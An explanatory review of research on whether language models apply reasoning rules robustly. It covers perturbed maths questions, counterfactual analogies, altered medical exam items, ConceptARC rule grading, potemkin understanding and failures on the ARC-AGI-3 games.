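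*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the names-and-numbers test on 20 of the open-weight models. Its statistical model accounts for differences in difficulty between questions and treats the 50 versions of each question as related. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

They also found that the rewritten questions contained larger numbers than the originals. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each question:

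*γ* = Σ log₁₀ *n*

Changing 44 and 58 to 440 and 580 raises *γ* by 2, one for each extra digit. After the analysis accounted for *γ*, about half of the remaining significant changes were no longer significant.

Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this problem and checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions. They found that 98.9% were correct on the original questions and 98.3% on the rewritten ones. If a solution takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, that difference would lower the score by about two points, but Gemma's score fell by about eight. Its arithmetic can explain some of the drop but probably not all of it, unless larger numbers also make it harder to set up the solution.

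The wording of the prompt mattered as well. Długosz and colleagues gave the eight affected models four other prompts, two in ordinary language and two that asked for a short computer program. For five of the models, the change was no longer significant with any of the four prompts. This doesn't prove that names and numbers have no effect on these models, especially with only 100 underlying questions. But the experiment gives little support for a general claim about all language models.

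### The smaller kiwis

The irrelevant statements caused much larger drops, too large for sampling error to explain. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted five and answered 185.

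Solved examples didn't fix the problem. Before asking the altered question, the team showed models eight solved versions of it without the irrelevant statement. Some weaker models improved a lot, but Llama 3 8B and Phi-3 did not.

One objection is that people usually mention things for a reason, so someone who mentions five small kiwis in a question may not want to count them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its irrelevant statements, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them to be truly irrelevant.

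The models' scores fell about as much on the full set as in the original study, but they fell by at most two points on the 117 approved questions, too little to distinguish from no change. In one statement that failed the check, a reviewer had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers. That should change the total, so a model is correct to take it into account.

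The post concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models, but in the post's own tests, GPT-4o, a model from the original study, also showed no clear drop on the approved questions. This suggests that the results differed mainly because the questions were different, rather than because models had advanced since 2024.

Another problem is that GPT-5.5, which approved the questions, may have removed statements that language models tend to misread as well as those that are ambiguous to people. The remaining questions would then be easier for the models being tested, which would bias the result in the opposite direction from keeping only questions that a model failed. Claude Opus 4.6 also checked the statements, and the two models often disagreed, with one approving 12% and the other 36%. The drop disappeared with either model's selection, but no people judged the questions.

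Ambiguity also doesn't excuse every error in the original study. One question asks how much Liam should pay now for school supplies that cost $291 at current prices, and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. It's hard to find a sensible reading of the question that makes this right.

Neither study showed the same questions to people, which would help separate reading errors from reasonable interpretations. If most people also subtract the small kiwis, the question is at fault.

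### Reordered alphabets

Research on analogies has gone further in comparing models with people. In *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the solver sees "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and has to change "l m n o" in the same way. The usual answer is "l m n p", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

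A model could have learned this from the countless alphabetical sequences in its training data. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell therefore tested reordered alphabets in *Using counterfactual tasks to evaluate the generality of analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). The following invented item shows how this works. The solver receives an alphabet in which *p* and *t* have swapped places:

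a b c d e f g h i j k l m n o t q r s p u v w x y z

The question is the same as before, but the answer is now "l m n t", since *t* comes after *o* in this alphabet. Among wrong answers, "l m n p" suggests that the solver fell back on the ordinary alphabet, and "l m n e" suggests that it learned to replace the last letter with *e*.

When the alphabet changed, people still did well on the simple problems, but the scores of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the robustness of analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell found that the contrast was weaker on more complex letter problems, because people and models both did poorly on them even with the ordinary alphabet.

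The follow-up also tested number grids and stories. In a number grid, the solver works out the pattern and fills in a missing entry. Moving the gap hurt the GPT models much more than people, but replacing the digits with symbols did not. In the story problems, the solver decides which of two stories better matches a third. The order of the two stories affected the models' choices but not people's. Rewording the stories may also have affected the models more than people, but the evidence was less clear.

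In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that a reordered alphabet also tests whether a model can keep track of positions in a list, something language models do badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it solved the altered problems.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule, because a program that moves one step along a list is only useful to a model that has worked out that it needs that step. But code is part of the harness, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could apply the rule reliably on its own, which is what Lewis and Mitchell had tested. They had also asked the models directly for the next letter in a reordered alphabet, and the models could usually give it, so difficulty reading the list is unlikely to explain all the errors on the simplest problems. The reply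 also doesn't explain why the position of a gap or the order of two stories should matter.

Both sides tested models that are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date. The disagreement is still useful because it separates finding a rule from carrying it out.

### None of the other answers

Suhana Bedi and colleagues tried a different change in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a medical examination set and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient's symptoms and the wrong options the same. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct.

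Every model did worse on the altered questions. Accuracy fell by about 38 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, 37 for GPT-4o, 34 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It fell less for the two reasoning models, by 16 points for o3-mini and 9 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's result is imprecise, because 9 points on a 68-question test is only six questions.

A model that worked out the diagnosis first and then looked for it among the options should notice that it's missing. The large drops suggest that the ordinary models often relied on recognising a familiar answer. But the edit also changes the task. Picking the best diagnosis listed is easier than being sure that every one is wrong, and many exam questions ask for the "most likely" diagnosis, which encourages the solver to choose the best one available. Doctors might also lose marks on the altered questions, but the study didn't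 test them, so it can't show how much of the drop is specific to language models.

### When people vary too

People also answer equivalent problems differently. They misread questions, make more mistakes with larger numbers and respond to how a choice is framed. It is therefore useful to compare how much people's and models' scores change between the same two versions. Suppose a new wording lowers people's scores from 95% to 90% and a model's from 95% to 60%. People's five-point drop suggests that the new wording is slightly harder, but the other 30 points of the model's drop need a different explanation.

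Of the experiments here, only Lewis and Mitchell's compares people with models. Its results support a real difference between people and the GPT models of the time on simple letter strings, and a weaker one on complex strings. Model results varied so much across the four versions of the Alice problem that a similar swing in people would be surprising, though people may not find all four equally easy. On the rewritten school problems, the effect in strong models is small enough that ordinary human inconsistency could match it.

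Sensitivity to details also doesn't mean that a model has no rule. GPT-4 could solve some versions of the Alice problem by sound reasoning, and could apply a letter rule with the help of code. But because performance varied so much between versions, a few correct answers were poor evidence of how a model would do on the next one. If a person explains correctly why Alice's brother has two sisters when Alice has one, we expect them to solve the version where she has four. For the models in these experiments, that expectation was often wrong.

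## Experiments that ask for the rule as well as the answer

If a model solves one version of the Alice problem and fails the next, something is clearly wrong. Consistently correct answers can be less informative, because different rules can produce the same answers. For instance, a test made up of shopping lists for the gratin couldn't distinguish a solver that doubles every ingredient from one that doubles every number. Some researchers therefore ask for the rule as well as the answer, or check whether a model that can state a rule can also use it.

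### Two rules that fit the same grids

Much of this work uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. The puzzles assume only knowledge that children typically have by the age of four, such as what an object is (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

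People see the grids as pictures, but models usually receive them as rows of digits, with 0 for black, 2 for red and so on. The digits are only labels, yet a model can treat them as quantities. This invented puzzle shows why that matters:

```
Demonstration 1        Demonstration 2        Test
0 2 0      0 2 0       3 0 0      3 0 0       0 0 7      ? ? ?
0 0 0  →   0 0 0       0 0 0  →   0 0 0       0 0 0  →   ? ? ?
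5 0 0      0 0 0       0 8 0      0 0 0       0 4 0      ? ? ?
```

The intended rule is to keep the upper coloured square and delete the lower one. In both demonstrations the upper square also has the smaller number, so "keep the smaller number" fits equally well. On the test grid, the intended rule keeps the 7 (orange) and the numerical rule keeps the 4 (yellow). If the 4 were above the 7, both rules would give the correct grid, and the score wouldn't show which one a solver had used. Someone who saw colours instead of numbers would be very unlikely to think of the numerical rule.

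### The rules behind correct answers

ConceptARC is a simpler set of ARC-style puzzles from 2023, designed to be easy for people. It has 480 test grids covering 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported a large gap between people and GPT-4 on these puzzles.

Two years later, the best models had caught up with people on accuracy, and Mitchell's group looked at the rules the models gave. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested the reasoning models o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. Each model had to state a rule in words as well as return a grid. The team presented the puzzles as either digits or images, and allowed the models to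 write and run Python code in some tests but not others.

Team members then graded the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it matched the one the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. One person graded each rule and another reviewed it. When four graders independently rated the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed on about 85%.

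In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the topmost and bottommost objects. Claude gave that rule, while Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. Gemini's rule fitted the demonstrations but produced the wrong test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude reached the right answer, but with a rule about the second-smallest of the least frequent numbers.

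Beger and colleagues compared the models with people, using unpublished data from the 2023 study. Its participants, recruited online, saw the puzzles as images, drew their answers and described their rules. The table shows the results for models that received the puzzles as digits and could use Python. The last four columns divide the correct grids according to the rule given with each.

| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
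|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (images) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is too low because graders couldn't classify nearly a fifth of the human rules. Excluding those rules raises it to 9%, still a third of o3's.

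Some of the unintended rules are ingenious. Some puzzles about overlapping shapes require the solver to find the shape at the bottom of the pile. In one, Claude calculated each colour's density (the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them) and chose the colour with the lowest. This rule gave the right answers for that puzzle because a partly covered shape shows fewer of its cells, but it would fail if a thin or hollow shape lay on top. About 70% of the rules models found that fitted the demonstrations of these overlap puzzles were unintended.

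The comparison with people is uneven because people saw colours, so they could not have found a shortcut based on colour numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might use some of the same shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. The digits don't seem to explain all the shortcuts, though, since 30% of o3's correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule when it worked from images. The image test is also imperfect, because o3 could use Python to turn an image back into numbers, and misreading an image can make an ordinary mistake look like a shortcut.

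### When accuracy is too high, and when it is too low

With images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but the share of intended rules they stated fell less. The next table gives the share of all 480 test grids for which each model produced the correct grid, and the share for which it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was correct. The shares of intended rules for digits are calculated from the team's published breakdown.

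| | Digits: correct grid | Digits: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the grids are written as digits, accuracy overstates how often o3 and Gemini found the intended abstraction, because unintended rules often lead to correct grids. Claude is an exception, since it stated the intended rule as often as o3 did even though its accuracy was 20 points lower. The gap arose partly because Claude sometimes laid out its grid in the wrong format. Accepting those grids would raise its accuracy to 59.2%.

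Accuracy on images understates how often all three models found the intended rule. When o3 stated that rule, its grid was wrong about 4% of the time with digits and 49% of the time with images. For Gemini the figure rose from 5% to 80%, and for Claude from 23% to 72%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put an object slightly out of place or confused colours. Access to Python raised o3's accuracy on images from 5.6% to 29.2%, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the picture. A low score on images may therefore be due more to misreading the picture than to failing to find the rule.

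Having to draw the answer also affects scores. In the counting puzzles, where the answer is often a short row of cells, o3 scored 80% with digits and people scored 61%. In puzzles that require removing stray marks and reproducing everything else, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%.

### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

A model could solve a puzzle with one rule and state a different one, so Beger and colleagues compared each stated rule with the grid the model had produced. When the puzzles were presented as digits, the rule matched the grid in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude.

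These figures make it unlikely that the models made up rules with no connection to their answers. But the check can't distinguish between two rules that give the same answer. If the 4 were above the 7 in the invented puzzle, a model could keep the upper square, state the rule as "keep the smaller number", and pass. A stronger check would test the model on new grids where the two rules give different answers, to see which rule its answers follow.

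The stated rules also varied from run to run. The team ran each model three times on 48 test grids, and the stated rule received the same grade in all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time. Some of that variation may come from the graders, who disagreed with one another. The overall share of each grade was much steadier, so we can reasonably say that o3 often relies on unintended rules, but it is risky to say that it solves a particular puzzle with one.

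People can also apply a rule correctly but describe it badly. All the unclassified human rules in the table belong to people who had solved the puzzle. Graders could also mark models down for their phrasing. In a puzzle about containment, Gemini decided which cells to change by checking whether the black area next to them connected to the edge of the grid. The team graded this rule as unintended because it didn't refer to inside and outside, but "connected to the edge" is a fair, if roundabout, definition of being outside.

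A few demonstrations usually fit more than one rule. For example, "Clear the bottom row" also fits the invented puzzle and gives the intended answer on the test grid. Beger and colleagues count unintended rules as a mismatch with the way people see the puzzles, rather than as wrong. The mismatch matters here because ARC's makers chose the puzzles to measure humanlike abstraction. For other purposes, an unintended rule causes trouble only when it gives a different answer from the intended rule on a new case.

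### Defining a rhyme scheme and writing one

The intended rule is easier to identify when it is a definition people already share. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked models to define a concept and then use it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

Mancoridis and colleagues start by explaining that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for example, will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions can therefore catch these misunderstandings, and the researchers call such a set of questions a keystone.

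More formally, an interpretation *f* labels every possible example or definition of a concept as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if it is a minimal set with this property, where *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations that people might hold:

if *f* ∈ *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A model has potemkin understanding if it matches *f*\* on the whole keystone but differs from it somewhere else. If models can do this, passing an exam that works for people doesn't show that a model understands the subject.

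The team used definitions as the keystone and tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. After defining a concept, a model had to judge whether examples fit it, write examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

The potemkin rate is the share of these further questions that a model answers wrongly, counting only concepts it defined correctly. For yes-or-no questions, the team doubles the share so that a rate of 1 matches random guessing.

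For example, in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained this correctly, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised the mistake. An invented example of the same mistake is four lines ending in "rain", "door", "light" and "floor", where only the second and fourth rhyme. Suppose a model defines ABAB correctly but misjudges 6 of 20 verses and writes 4 faulty verses out of 10. Its potemkin rate is 0.6 for judging (2 × 0.3) and 0.4 for writing. If its definition had been wrong, none of these answers would count towards the rate.

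The seven models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Their average potemkin rate was 0.55 for judging examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them. The rate for judging is doubled, so 0.55 means that about 28% of the judgements were wrong, a smaller share than for writing or editing.

How surprising these rates are depends on how people would do on the same tasks. A definition is a keystone only if people who can give it almost always use the concept correctly, but many students can recite definitions they can't apply. Some of the tasks also look hard. For the psychological biases, models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and match behavioural scientists' labels. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might still miss it in one of these posts.

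Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes they think a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. The rhyme scheme example is persuasive, but examples can't establish how often people would fail. The team also tried a stricter keystone, which required several correct judgements as well as the definition, and found that meeting it made further success only modestly more likely.

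Another of their tests needs no human baseline because it compares each model with itself. A model writes an example of a concept, or something that deliberately isn't one, and then judges its own text in a separate conversation. The score runs from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so both often contradicted themselves. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.04, yet its potemkin rates ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. It therefore failed to recognise most of its mistakes when asked again, so self-contradiction can't be the general explanation for the high rates.

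### Rising ARC scores and a familiar format

Meanwhile, accuracy on ARC's own puzzles rose quickly. The best program in the 2024 ARC-AGI-1 competition solved about 54% of a private set of puzzles. Soon afterwards, an early version of o3 scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on a different set. By 2026, leading models were scoring close to 100%.

ARC Prize released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in early 2025. Chollet and colleagues report that the best competition entry that year scored 24% on the private set. Gemini 3 Pro reached 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. It reached 54% at $31 per puzzle in a harness from the company Poetiq that repeatedly checked and refined the model's solutions. These late-2025 scores come from different sets of puzzles and very different budgets, so they show the direction of progress more reliably than its size. ARC Prize has since added the game-based ARC-AGI-3.

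Human scores on ARC also need careful interpretation. Two to ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. This shows that people can solve the puzzles, but not that a typical person would solve them all. On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, people averaged 64%.

Chollet and colleagues also found signs that models already knew ARC's format. ARC Prize's test prompt mentions only digits, not ARC or colours, but in its reasoning trace Gemini 3 Deep Think called the 3s green and the 6s magenta, the colours ARC uses. The model had evidently learned the format from its training data, but that doesn't mean it had seen the private test puzzles. The researchers say they can't measure how much the familiarity helped, or tell whether developers had trained for ARC on purpose.

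In a small experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit in the puzzles with a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, and left everything else the same. Over two runs, GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, and from 23% to 15% on the ARC-AGI-2 set. The team suspects that the model had adapted too closely to the usual digits. Another possibility is that rows of punctuation are harder for a language model to read, regardless of its training. Either way, GPT-5.2's performance depended on the choice of symbols, which should have been interchangeable labels.

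### New puzzles, ten grids at a time

Fresh puzzles reduce the risk of contamination. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts, along with 1,600 new puzzles made with it. Each puzzle has three demonstrations and ten test grids, so a rule that works only by coincidence is less likely to pass.

The team tested eight open-weight reasoning models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten grids in only 23% of them.

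Unreliable rules probably explain some of that gap, but a model with the right rule can still draw a grid incorrectly. If it drew each grid correctly 90% of the time, it would get all ten right in only about 35% of puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues graded grids and didn't ask for rules, so they can't distinguish drawing mistakes from wrong rules.

The eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. Contamination may have raised the score on the original puzzles, which have been public since 2023. The new puzzles may also be harder. In the original counting puzzles, for example, the answer is usually a separate bar, while in the new ones the solver has to draw the count on top of the existing grid.

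Mondorf and colleagues also tested how much the number of demonstrations matters. They trained a small model from scratch on the three demonstrations for each puzzle, and it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten in 58%. Extra demonstrations exclude more unintended rules, but they also give the model more training data, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

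### Five more ways to use a rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, combined ARC with the potemkin test and applied it to five newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. They used the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Besides the usual task of producing the output grid, each model faced five others, each in a new conversation:

- Definition: write a program that carries out the rule.
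- Classification: judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, and get all five right.
- Generation: invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing it too much.
- Inversion: find an input grid that would lead to a given output grid.

A computer can check the program on many grids, so nobody has to interpret a rule written in words. But the result still depends on which rule the testers choose as the intended one. In one puzzle, each row of a 3 × 3 grid has one grey cell, and its position determines the row's new colour. An earlier project extended this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. That extension fits the demonstrations, but a solver would have no reason to guess it. When the team checked the models' programs against such extended versions of the puzzles, about 3% passed.

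Accuracy on the usual task poorly predicted which model could do more with a rule. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude all scored between 84% and 89% on that task, but Gemini passed all five additional tasks on 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. Kimi scored 63% on the usual task, ten points below MiniMax, but passed all five additional tasks on 39% of the puzzles, compared with 21% for MiniMax.

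Much of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five unrelated tasks 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time. To see whether varied tasks expose failures that repetition wouldn't, the team retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every task. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tasks and in 20.2% of trials with one task repeated five times. Without the generation task, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures therefore look like general unreliability, with little sign of a specific gap between stating a rule and using it.

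Beger, Yi and Mitchell also report that models often contradict their own correct programs. When a model's program passed the puzzle's original examples but the model answered another task wrongly, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected if most of these programs were fully correct, because a fully correct program can't agree with a wrong answer. The figure does show that the wrong answers rarely came from a hidden flaw in the program, but it doesn't show how often a model with a correct program makes a mistake.

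Results were far lower on 50 new puzzles that the team wrote by hand. No model passed all five tasks on more than 8% of them. The models ran mostly at low reasoning effort, so they may be able to score higher. They also accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong output grids that people had made for these puzzles, although they caught most of the errors that a computer had introduced. Two or three team members had tried the usual task on each puzzle, and the team kept the puzzle if at least one of them succeeded. The team didn't measure how often people would pass the other five tasks, or how many of the human-made errors another person would notice.

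## Records of play in unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

The solver of an ARC grid puzzle gets all the evidence at the start, while players of a game without instructions have to gather it by trying moves and watching what happens. Unlike a finished grid, a recording of the moves can show when a player found something out and whether they ever used it.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of 135 such games. The best models scored under 1% that spring, and ARC Prize studied recordings of their play to find out why. In September a newer model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The first harness kept discarding what the models had worked out, so the gap between the two scores casts doubt on the spring results too.

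### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can use some mix of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar objects, and tried to avoid any likeness to existing video games. Each game has a four-character code, such as cd82, instead of a real name, which might reveal the idea behind the game.

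A game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Nobody tells the player what counts as winning. A model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win, but its instructions include one line about memory: "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

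ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, which it calls semi-private, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The unpublished games are harder for both people and models. The recordings that anyone can study are of the published games, not the semi-private ones used for official scores.

### What people could do

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, paying them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They had never seen the games, had one attempt at each, and received the same instructions as the models. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

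A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of the ten or so people who tried it finished every level. ARC Prize summarizes this as "humans can solve 100% of the environments", which is easy to misread. In the records of the public games in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. These records don't support the claim by the newsletter writer Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (July 2026), that people reliably score above 90%.

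### Counting moves

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a model takes with the number of actions people needed. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score. ARC Prize chose this measure to penalise blind searching. In a preview contest in 2025, the winning program had scored 12.58% largely by looking for actions that changed the screen.

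For each level *l* that the model finishes, the score is:

*S*ₗ = min(1.15, (*h*ₗ / *a*ₗ)²)

Here *a* is the model's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among first-time players who finished the level. If the number of those players is even, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. Because the ratio is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the credit. An unfinished level scores zero.

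The cap lets fast play on one level make up a little for slow play on another. ARC Prize gives 1.15 as the maximum score in both the text of its paper and its *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, and *VISTA* (2026), a paper that used the official scorer, gives the same formula as above. The formula printed in ARC Prize's paper puts the cap inside the square, which would allow a score of 1.32.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with *n* levels, of which the model finishes the first *k*, the game score is:

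*E* = min( (1 + 2 + … + *k*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*), (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*) )

The benchmark score is the average over all games. In the following invented game of six levels, the model finishes three:

| Level | Human baseline | Model | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 actions | 8 actions | 1.15 (capped from 1.56) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 actions | 40 actions | 0.25 | 0.50 |
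| 3 | 30 actions | 100 actions | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 4 to 6 | | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 21, so the game score is 1.92 / 21, or 9.1%. If the model had matched people on all three levels, it would have scored 6 / 21, or 28.6%, the maximum for three levels.

momom2, in a forum post, calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get the result it wanted. Games that people found too hard never entered the benchmark, and only people who finished a level helped to set its baseline. That is a fair complaint about the 100%, but it doesn't explain the other figure. A model that finished just the first level of every six-level game, at human speed, would score 1 / 21, or nearly 5%. To stay under 1%, a model has to fail most of the first levels or waste a great many moves on them.

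### Reading 160 recordings

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch, 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recordings of these two models playing the public games for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

They wrote out a winning strategy for each game. Two AI coding tools, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, then compared the models' reasoning traces with these strategies to find where each attempt went wrong, and looked for patterns across games and the two models. Finally, a person checked the findings.

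ARC Prize doesn't report how many recordings showed each kind of failure, how many traces the person read, or how often the person disagreed with the tools. Beger and colleagues did publish an agreement rate for their ConceptARC grading. ARC Prize's examples are therefore good evidence that these failures happen, but we can't infer much from them about how often.

GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" meant to make it describe how it understood the game and what it would try next. Having to give these descriptions may change how a model plays.

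### A container of paint

The most common failure, according to ARC Prize, was to see what a move did without working out what it was for. The game cd82 gives the player a container of paint and shows a small picture at the top left. The player has to turn the container the right way and dip it, so that the paint reproduces the picture. Opus 4.7 got this far:

1. By step 4 it knew that the key called ACTION3 rotated the container.
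2. By step 6 it had seen that ACTION5 poured or dipped paint.
3. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the container, dip it and match the picture.

Opus scored 0% on cd82. It had the details it needed but did not work out the game's purpose, which players have to discover for themselves. The car wash question does state its purpose, but models lose track of it. Most people discovered the purpose of cd82. Of 11 players, 8 finished all six levels and at least 10 finished the first two.

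In cn04, Opus had correctly worked out by step 23 that it should rotate a shape and then place it. But it pursued the wrong goal, trying to make whole shapes overlap. By step 60 it was also mistaking changes in the top row for progress, an error that can make a player think a wrong approach is working for a long time.

### Games the models already knew

Both models also kept interpreting the new games as old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 took the paint in cd82 for a simulation of falling sand, or for Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading colours. In ls20, which ARC Prize describes as a game about key combinations, it settled on Breakout, an arcade game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes the model's reasoning: "The central object might be the ball."

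ARC Prize calls this the wrong level of abstraction. Some of what a player knows from Breakout applies to a new game, such as that they probably control one of the objects on the screen. But GPT-5.5 carried over far too much detail, including the ball, paddle and bricks, and then spent its moves testing for things that ls20 doesn't contain.

ARC Prize's designers tried to avoid any likeness to existing games, so close analogies were likely to fail. Guessing that a new game works like an old one is often a good start with ordinary video games, but the benchmark penalises this habit. The Decoder adds that a person who knew Breakout would almost never make GPT-5.5's mistake. That sounds right, but nobody has checked. The human recordings that ARC Prize released show the players' moves but not their thoughts.

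### A level won by accident

The records from ka59 show how a win can mislead. The first level has two characters and two target outlines. Opus played it like this:

1. It clicked, saw the result and concluded that a click teleports the active character.
2. It acted on that theory and finished the level in 37 actions. The theory was wrong, but the level was forgiving enough for it to work.
3. Level 2 required the real mechanic, which involves matching shapes and pushing. Opus turned its theory into a firmer rule, to click each target in order to fill it.
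4. The rule didn't work, and Opus never recovered.

ARC Prize mentions that the player can switch to the second character. A click may therefore have switched control between the characters, which would look like one character jumping across the board to anyone who didn't realize there were two. Whatever the exact mechanic, Opus had found an unintended rule that worked on the first level and failed on the second.

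Opus finished only the first of seven levels in ka59 and scored 2.04%. That level carries 1/28 of the weight, so the most Opus could earn from it was 3.6%. Working backwards from the score gives a human baseline of about 28 actions for the level, compared with Opus's 37. Opus was therefore reasonably quick on the level it finished, and its score is low almost entirely because it didn't finish the other six.

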